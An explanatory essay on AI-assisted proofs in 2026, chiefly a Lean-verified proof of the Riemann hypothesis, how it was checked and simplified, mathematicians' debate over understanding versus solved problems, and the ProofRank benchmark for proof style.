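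The third question is whether the code proves that statement or one that only looks the same. For example, if someone had redefined the zeta function to always equal 1, it would have no zeros, and the claim that all its zeros lie on the line would be true but worthless. To rule out such changes, the checkers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly this statement.

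The proof could still be invalid if it exploits a fault in Lean. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, have allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. For two of these checkers there is even a formal guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no invalid proof can get past them. They worked on an exported copy with no runnable code, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

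These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, observes that they don't explain the proof. Torres also describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same result without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within about eight hours readers had used AI models to find problems in it. People could read Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but they couldn't rely on it.

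### How the argument works

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the Riemann hypothesis in finite number systems. That version involves counting the solutions of an equation. The method limits their number by building a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. For a given degree, more repeats give a better bound. For example, a polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a fivefold root, the equation has at most 12 solutions.

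Repeated roots are hard to imitate with whole numbers because mathematicians detect them by taking derivatives, and a whole number has no obvious derivative. Claude suggested using a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift stands in for one repetition. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million.

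Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises that expert guidance lasted months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. The two accounts are compatible. Alpöge chose a promising place to start, and Claude seems to have supplied many of the later ideas, including the length of the chain. Choosing a good starting point is a large part of research, so a leaderboard that credited Claude with the theorem would leave out Alpöge's contribution.

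According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, the proof has three main steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over primes, after subtracting their expected size, stay below a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than √*x*. They do so throughout long stretches of numbers, each running from some *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million.
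2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would push one of these sums through the ceiling, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists understand well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which needs the theta lifts and much of the rest of modern number theory.

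### Guides to the proof

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the proof and two new results about fluids from most to least "digested". Both fluid results show that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. For fluids without friction, there is a proof that people can read and a Lean version. For fluids with friction, the strategy is broadly clear, but somebody still has to write the paper properly. Experts had expected this strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean.

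Alpöge worked on all three results with heavy use of AI, so using AI doesn't by itself make a proof unreadable. Tao was ranking only these three results, not proposing a general scale. He expected mathematicians to take some time to digest the last one, though he thought being able to ask a human author about it would help.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages the day after the release to 265 the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes the guide as a working draft in the style of classical number theory. It covers the ordinary zeta function but not the related functions to which Alpöge's result also applies.

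Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems. The main inequality is the hard part, and he reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. A reader who works through all 265 pages will therefore see why the Riemann hypothesis follows from these thirteen statements, but will have to trust the Lean code for the statements themselves. This is still a big improvement on 17 million lines, because a number theorist can study any of the thirteen separately, and Rubinstein works out the simplest case of the construction in full.

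The guide also lacks the certainty of the Lean proof, because a computer can't confirm that the English describes the same argument as the code. Torres mentions a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch between the written proof of an earlier OpenAI result about fluids and the Lean proof accompanying it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the original proof's length had little to do with its new ideas. In the QbitAI report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) says the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked.

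Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026, took 13 million lines. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof follows an exposition from 1995, which mathematicians could already read. So two Lean proofs of similar length can be at opposite ends of Tao's range.

Volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann proof by automatically deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. This saved only about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, with explanations and a guide to the code. Claude wrote both editions in full, with direction and advice from Sernau and colleagues.

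Sernau has described the method only briefly. The original proof nested definitions inside other definitions across thousands of files, which hid repeated work. Sernau and Claude expanded them into one long argument, looked for simplifications, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed the need for a whole section related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in number theory. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Rubinstein checked that it proves the same five theorems, and all six checkers he used accepted it.

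The shorter proof may not be better understood yet, but it should be easier to understand. Like the replaceable configurations in the four-colour proof, the section on Vandiver's conjecture can't be the reason the theorem is true, so readers can now ignore it. They also have far less text to search for the new ideas. Jay estimates that a written version of the compact proof would take under 1,300 pages, assuming that the original would have filled 250,000, as Alpöge first said. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke, and gives 60,000 pages instead. That would lower Jay's estimate to about 310 pages. Both estimates are rough, because the compact code probably fits more into each line.

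But making code shorter can make it harder to follow. In Lean, the single command "ring" proves that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². A version that spells out the algebra is longer, but a beginner would learn more from it. Similarly, the readable edition of Sernau's proof is four times as long as the other, but it is the better starting point for anyone who wants to learn the proof. When Jay's report appeared on 26 November, no mathematician had read either edition all the way through. A computer could check the new proof much faster than the old one, but people understood it hardly any better.

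The rewrite may reveal more about Claude's understanding than about readers' understanding. Claude replaced some arguments with different ones and explained the whole proof, which is close to what Hills's account requires. This is better evidence of understanding than the original 17 million lines, which a system could in principle have assembled piece by piece without grasping the whole proof. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Sernau has kept most of the method private and nobody has reported how well the explanations work. A tester could ask Claude which of the main steps would still hold if the problem changed, then have number theorists judge the answers.

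At least one system besides Claude could also shorten the proof. Jay quotes a developer who had used GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription, to finish about 70% of a short version, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic's came out.

### What remained unexplained in December

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, builds on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation. It starts from a sum over inert primes, which are primes that stay prime in a larger number system. For example, among the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers, 3 is inert, but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*).

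Holtz needs to bound only the average of this sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, rather than the sum at every point of a long stretch. These points are very sparse, but a zero to the right of the line would still have a detectable effect on the sum. This simplification helps a reader see how little the last part of the argument requires. But Holtz states clearly that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound.

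The illustrated guide, Rubinstein's draft and Holtz's paper therefore all explain the same end of the proof. A number theorist can learn from them why the inequality is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. None of them fully explains why the inequality is true, which is the part of the proof that contains the new ideas. Pagel expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but says nobody knows where they are. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

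That may be too pessimistic. Alpöge predicted in his announcement that others would simplify the argument massively, and they did so within a week. Claude can also answer questions about the proof, which was not possible with Appel and Haken's printouts. But the quick progress so far has been on the parts closest to what number theorists already knew.

### Two proofs that were easier to learn from

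Two other theorems from autumn 2026 also have AI proofs and Lean certificates. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, about puzzles in which you colour a set of objects and each rule links two of them, so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily solve the puzzle by picking an object, trying each colour for it and following the rules from there. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which nearly all, but not all, the rules can hold together from one in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

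This affects many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A well-known method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI published the proof in its mass release on 6 October 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An expert could therefore identify its main new idea, which nobody has yet done for the hardest part of the Riemann proof.

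The paper was nevertheless hard to follow. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read even for experts. A colleague of the commentator asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. If the new version is accurate, much of the difficulty came from the writing rather than the mathematics, and OpenAI could have fixed it before publication. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to make the proof readable and to tell readers which steps are new and which are well known.

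The other theorem is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It concerns polynomials that combine many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies a fair amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. Both conditions matter. For example, the average of a thousand inputs has degree 1, but no single input changes it much. It fails the second condition because its value is nearly always close to ½ for random inputs.

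The result limits what quantum computers can do. When a quantum computer reads only a few pieces of its data, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential piece, then the most influential of those that remain, and soon estimate the answer for most inputs. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't use exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

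A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof in early November, on the third day of a run with an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

A leaderboard that counted solved problems would give each of these three theorems one point. Their readers were in very different positions in early December:

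| Theorem | Solved | Passed Lean's checks | What experts could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Yes | The proof as a whole |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | Yes | The new construction, in a paper that was hard to read |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Why the main inequality is enough, but not why it holds |

The last column is a rough judgement based on what a few experts have written, and it can change. The Unique Games proof had been public for six weeks longer than the Riemann proof, and the Riemann proof draws on far more mathematics. The order also doesn't measure how well the AI systems understood their own proofs. But a mathematician deciding which of the three proofs to study would learn more from the last column than from the other two columns.

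## The Fields medallists' declaration and the replies to it

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof was announced, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the use of open problems as a benchmark for AI. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on his blog on 11 September. Five days later it had more than 7,200 signatures, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

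OpenAI prompted the declaration when it announced on 8 September that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the model proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean code. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the full text.

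### Why solving was a good sign

The signatories say that the main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. A famous problem used to be a good test of progress because people needed new insights and methods to solve it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. In 1990, the number of solved problems was therefore also a rough count of new ideas that people had understood.

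That no longer works if a machine can produce the solution without any person having the insight. A company that rewards its systems only for solutions can then get many more solutions without anyone understanding more mathematics. Gamburd suggests that the same thing happens in training. A proof checker can automatically test whether a proof is valid, but not whether a person could follow it, so training a model only on the checker's results does not favor readable proofs. Developers could also reward readability, but they would need a way to judge it.

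The signatories also make the stronger claim that producing solutions en masse could do damage. Companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or citing the people whose ideas they use. Supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and a student who spends years on one learns to ask new questions as well as answer the old one. New ideas also need mathematicians who are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

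The weaker claim is well supported. Liam Price could not check his own solution to problem 1196, and Levent Alpöge had not mastered large parts of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the signatories exaggerate how well the proxy used to work when they call a solution a "certain sign" of new insight. The four-colour proof is the obvious exception, although it did give mathematicians a better method of discharging.

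The stronger claim needs more evidence, because a proof that nobody understands doesn't by itself remove any understanding that people already have. It does harm only if it discourages people from doing the work that leads to understanding, as Thurston believed his early theorems about foliations had done. The case of students seems the most worrying. If an AI company posts a solution to a problem that a doctoral student has spent two years on, the student keeps everything they learned in that time but may no longer have a result that will get them a job.

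### Bessis's theorem economy

Students are in this position because the mathematics profession rewards theorems. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had described the problem in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He writes that, by the profession's unwritten rules, mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining things counts against them, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems.

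Bessis's main example is his own career. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, he generalised Garside theory, a specialised part of algebra. The hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The proof then took only a few pages. He later used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. That theorem made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were much better work.

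He also describes a theorem he announced in a remark at the bottom of his last conference slide and never wrote up. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it into a proper theory. But by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so, because the second person to prove a theorem usually gets much less credit, even if theirs is the proof that people learn from. An AI company that releases hundreds of proofs could have this effect on hundreds of problems at once.

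Bessis thinks theorems worked as a currency because proving them is so hard for people that they had to build and absorb new concepts to do it. Universities that rewarded theorems were therefore getting the concepts too. The signatories make a similar argument, but Bessis puts much of the blame on mathematicians, who chose what to reward.

One career is not much evidence about a profession, and his definitions did bring him some reward. Other mathematicians cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. But mathematicians took up the work slowly and for their own purposes, whereas a hiring committee can see at once that somebody has proved a famous conjecture.

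### Gowers and the differences between cubes

Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with his own attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and wanted to show that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never itself a cube. So he wrote out the differences, then the differences between those, and so on:

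```
1   8   27   64   125
  7   19   37   61
    12   18   24
       6    6
```

The last row is constant at 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers found that the last row for fourth powers is constant at 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that the pattern seemed to continue. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

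The story supports the signatories, since it shows how much a person can learn from a problem without solving it. It also suggests a limit to their worry about fertile ground. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but because Gowers didn't know that, he learned just as much as he would have from an unsolved problem. A solved problem is still good for learning, and what it mainly loses is the chance to earn credit, so the difficulty comes back to what the profession rewards.

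Gowers disagrees about the goal. He sees mathematicians as ranging from those who mostly want to understand things, and solve problems to do so, to those who mostly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics, at least until now, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

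This is a fair objection to the signatories' wording, but it doesn't settle what mathematics is for. People's motives for working in a field can differ from the reasons the field is valuable. A doctor may enjoy making difficult diagnoses more than seeing patients recover, but a hospital should still count the recoveries. Gowers seems to see this, because he suspects that most of the signatories care less about any individual's understanding than about what mathematicians understand collectively.

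AI also causes a different kind of loss for a mathematician who wants above all to solve problems. When a machine solves a problem first, the problem is solved, but a mathematician who wanted to solve it personally has lost the chance to be first, however clearly the machine explains the answer.

### Nguyen on understanding that comes later

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in his reply, which Proofs and Prompts republished, he predicts that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. What mathematicians accept as a proof has changed before, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Many mathematicians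 may have to work together to understand what an AI proof means, and Nguyen thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

He also points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested, as Kauffman did with the four-colour theorem. On this view, a large stock of machine-checked theorems gives mathematicians more to build on, and they can study whichever proofs interest them.

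Nguyen is right that understanding is selective, but a theorem that one mathematician hasn't understood is different from one that nobody has. When a mathematician uses part of the classification of finite simple groups without having read it, the people who wrote that part understood it, and others can ask them or read their papers. In early December 2026 nobody could explain the main inequality in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts may well come to understand it, as Nguyen expects, but his past examples don't show that they will, because in those cases people had understood the pieces from the start.

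Nguyen's comparison with navigation has a similar weakness. Finding one's longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem, and he says nobody minds that satellites now do it for us. But sailors wanted to know their position, which satellites give them. If mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, a certificate that it is true is not enough. Nguyen would reply that understanding is partly a luxury and that truths are useful without it. He and the signatories disagree most about this question of values.

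### Doğan and Litt on what mathematicians rewarded

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, was dissatisfied with the declaration for almost the opposite reason. In his reply, also in Proofs and Prompts, he fully agrees that mathematics is about understanding. He writes that large companies naturally have different goals from mathematicians and that it is naive to complain about this. He objects instead to departments counting papers, journals competing for results, and committees judging postdocs by their publication lists. He argues that it would be strange for mathematicians to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thinks the twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to call for a different system of rewards.

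Doğan also asks why anybody should assume that machines will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. The evidence so far is mixed. First Proof's referees still found the exposition weak in October 2026, but Claude rewrote both the Unique Games proof and the Riemann proof in a more readable form when people asked. So the poor explanations may partly reflect what developers asked for. The signatories' main argument doesn't depend on the assumption Doğan questions, however, because even a good explanation takes time to read, and companies can produce proofs faster than people can study them.

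In *A beginning for mathematics*, posted on 13 September, Daniel Litt (2026) considers the case where the machine does explain well. Litt, the Toronto mathematician who had complained about the garbage in the first round of First Proof, begins by observing that mathematicians have no agreed goal. He thinks they are trying to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians, but in practice they have measured this by theorems proved. He argues that proving theorems can't be the real goal, because a computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever without regard to what any statement means. Solving open problems can't be the goal either, since the computer could first list every possible statement in alphabetical order as a conjecture.

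Litt then imagines that the computer understands its theorems, explains them beautifully, chooses the questions people care about and asks deep new ones. Even this machine, he says, would not by itself produce human understanding, because somebody has to read the explanations, get confused and talk to other people about them. He therefore expects more need for human mathematicians than ever, though in a changed profession.

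Litt disagrees with the signatories about the source of the problem. They mostly address the companies' race to solve problems, while he thinks the basic issue is the technology, and that mathematics would face it even if the companies behaved well or moved on to something else. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk he gave the month before, Litt (2026) imagined how mathematical progress might stall even though AI was far better at mathematics than any person.

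Litt also warns against the easy fix of having universities reward building theories, asking questions and explaining instead of proving theorems. AI is arguably still worse than people at those skills, but models improve faster than universities change their rules. A department that took five years to start counting expository papers might find AI already producing those in bulk too.

### Evidence that could settle some of it

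No experiment can show whether mathematicians ought to care more about understanding or solutions, though a survey could show how many are at each end of Gowers's spectrum. But the dispute between Nguyen and the signatories is partly factual, because they expect different things to happen after an AI system proves a theorem.

Researchers could follow a random sample of AI proofs and comparable human proofs for several years, and record how many are simplified, are taught in a graduate course or provide a method for a new result. Their conclusion could depend on whether they measured the share of solutions that people understood or the number. Suppose that people solve 50 notable problems a year and eventually understand 40 of the solutions well enough to teach them. AI then solves 1,000 a year, and people come to understand 80 of those solutions. The share has fallen from 80% to 8%, but the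 amount of mathematics that people understand is growing twice as fast. Nguyen could cite the faster growth. The signatories could cite the falling share, but to show that AI was destroying fertile ground, they would need to show that people were coming to understand fewer than 40 solutions a year.

The examples so far are encouraging but unrepresentative. Mathematicians improved on OpenAI's unit distance proof within weeks, and volunteers began writing guides to the Riemann proof within days. These were among the most famous results of the year, and most AI proofs will have far fewer readers.

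How people use AI also seems to matter. Gamburd relates that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge and with machine assistance on a problem closely related to Navier–Stokes, explained the main ideas to Tao by phone in half an hour. If mathematicians who use AI can usually do this, then solving a problem still shows understanding, except when people publish results they can't explain.

Two proposed tests bear on whether a machine needs concepts to solve hard problems. In August, Gowers had observed that AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, which a system can find by knowing a lot and trying many unlikely approaches. As Gamburd reports, he wanted to see theorems with methods that are new and surprising but that seem natural in hindsight. The other test comes from the number theorist Peter Sarnak. He would give a system no human mathematics at all and ask it whether a conjecture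 of Ramanujan's is true. To state it, multiply out

*x* (1 − *x*)²⁴ (1 − *x*²)²⁴ (1 − *x*³)²⁴ …

and look at the number in front of *x*^*p*, where *p* is prime. Ramanujan conjectured that its size is never more than 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 2 the number is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne, one of the 25 signatories, proved the conjecture in the 1970s with the help of a large body of abstract theory.

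Sarnak expects the system to fail, because he thinks such theorems depend on theories people have built. If it succeeded, he says, we could know that important statements are true without understanding why. A success would be strong evidence against treating solved problems as a proxy for understanding. A failure would be less informative, because the systems that now solve open problems have learned from the human literature, including Deligne's theory. They can use concepts they would never have invented and still produce proofs that nobody follows.

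### AGMAI's recommendations

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group of nine, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group describes itself as unpaid and willing to advise any AI company. Gowers is a member, as is Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the original impetus was OpenAI's response to the declaration.

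The group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do so anyway, and the advice depends on whether anybody understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it, they should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it.

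If nobody does, AGMAI wants the company to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. It also wants the company to have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper and to formalize as much of it as possible in Lean. For each result, the company should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how it chose the problems and say how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. AGMAI strongly recommends that companies not use mathematical results to market their models.

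Reporting failures, as requested, would fix one of the worst faults of the Erdős tally. The marketing rule is much vaguer, because almost any announcement of a famous proof promotes the model that found it.

AGMAI also wants companies to help pay for people to understand the proofs, in proportion to each proof's importance and complexity. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend the money, so that companies could not direct what mathematicians study. This recommendation responds most directly to the declaration because companies would have to pay for each proof they release without an explanation, although AGMAI can't enforce any of this.

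### Several hundred results at once

OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI counted 372 results, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts 722 papers. The figures are compatible because many results come with several papers. For example, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science in 40 groups.

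OpenAI told a news agency that the model had tried about 4,000 problems (*OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, The Express Tribune, 2026). With 372 results, that suggests a success rate of roughly 9%, though some results are only partial solutions and the rate means little unless we know how hard the other problems were. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so experts probably didn't guide the model through them.

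OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company had followed AGMAI's advice, which it did in part.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an unreleased model, and called further testing important |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Publish the cost of each result | Estimated the computation as equivalent use of ChatGPT Pro |
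| Report failed attempts | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Put proofs in Lean as far as possible | Did so for many, and promised more |
| Pay for work on understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but reading one takes much longer. First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade about 40 fairly short proofs, and at that rate 722 papers would need more than 500 specialists. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also notes OpenAI's warning in the repository that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

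The harshest criticism came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had launched in early September. AHM's *Statements* (2026) objected that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's first request and that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement on his blog. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

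AHM goes too far when it also rejects the idea that the release advances mathematics. Mathematicians can now use the Unique Games Conjecture as a theorem, even if they find the proof hard to read. Some mathematicians did ask for solutions, including Erdős, who offered money for them. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because OpenAI alone decided which problems the model would try and when everyone else would have to deal with the results.

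Other critics objected mainly to the quality of the papers. *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (吕, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz complained of incomprehensible constructions, vague steps and baffling citations in OpenAI's work on the Unique Games Conjecture. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University thought AI could help with problems that had been out of reach, but wanted companies to publish in a form that others could check, understand and build on.

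OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, on 26 October, which included the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of researchers to understand the results and advise on how to release them. OpenAI concedes much of what the signatories had argued by calling a proof raw data, since this means that the work of understanding begins after a correct solution is found. Its plan also leaves most of that work to people outside the company. Whether the shepherds can manage the work will depend on how many proofs they get and who pays for their time.

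### Judging people by more than their papers

Some mathematicians have begun to answer Doğan's complaint about their own institutions. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at a summit at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and credit people for taking part in large shared projects.

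*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) makes the more specific proposal that departments stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work. A published proof is no longer good evidence that its author understands it, but a committee can ask the candidate which step would fail if one of the assumptions changed. Such questioning may favour people who think quickly in front of an audience over equally good mathematicians who don't, and it takes far longer than counting papers. Harvard CMSA accepts that many of its recommendations will mean extra work for faculty, at least for a while.

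## ProofRank and other scores for the quality of reasoning

It takes hours to question a candidate, or to read a proof closely enough to judge how much it explains, so some researchers have tried to get language models to grade proofs for more than correctness. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) introduced ProofRank in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, as a benchmark that compares the style of models' correct proofs. They accept that mathematicians disagree about what makes a proof good, and that a proof short enough for an expert may be hard for a student to follow, so they use five proxies rather than trying to measure quality directly.

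### The five measures

ProofRank has 382 hard problems from high-school competitions such as AIME. Each has a short final answer, but the model must also write a complete proof. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the answer matches the key and that the argument leaves out no important step. These checks were correct on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions.

Conciseness measures how little of a proof is padding. GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof *p* as far as it can without changing the argument. If the result is *p*′, and |*p*| is the number of English words in *p*, the score is

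*C*(*p*) = |*p*| / |*p*′|.

A ratio of 2 means that half the words could be cut. The proof with the lower ratio wins, unless the two ratios are within 10% of each other, which counts as a tie.

Computational ease is how well a proof avoids long calculations and lists of cases. Cognitive simplicity is how easy its ideas are to follow, regardless of how much calculation it involves. For each measure, GPT-OSS-120B compares two proofs of the same problem and picks the better one.

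Diversity is how many different methods a model uses when it solves the same problem four times. GPT-OSS-120B sorts the correct solutions by method. If a share *P*ⱼ of them uses method *j*, the score is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *P*ⱼ log *P*ⱼ,

which is zero when every solution uses the same method and highest when they all differ. Adaptivity is whether a model can solve a problem by a method that the prompt specifies. The researchers collected 445 such methods from human solutions to 237 of the problems.

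Each measure produces wins, losses and ties between pairs of models, which a formula turns into ratings. If model *a* has strength *β*ₐ and model *b* has strength *β*ᵦ, the chance that *a* wins is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*β*ᵦ − *β*ₐ)), and a model's rating is 1200 + 400*β*. A model with a 400-point lead over another has about a 73% chance of winning.

For the first four measures, ProofRank counts only correct proofs. When Petrov and colleagues dropped this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, lost 376 points on the computational ease measure. Step 3.5 Flash, which had solved about a third of the problems, gained 326 because many of its wrong proofs were simple and vague, and a proof can look elegant when it skips the hard part.

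### Two proofs about *n*³ − *n*

For every whole number *n*, *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6. One proof goes through the cases:

> Let *r* be the remainder when *n* is divided by 6. Then *n*³ − *n* differs from *r*³ − *r* by a multiple of 6. For *r* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, *r*³ − *r* is 0, 0, 6, 24, 60, 120, which are all multiples of 6.

Another uses a single idea, here with the sort of padding that models often add:

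> We want to show that *n*³ − *n* is always a multiple of 6. Notice that *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. One of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. So the product is a multiple of 6, as we wanted to show.

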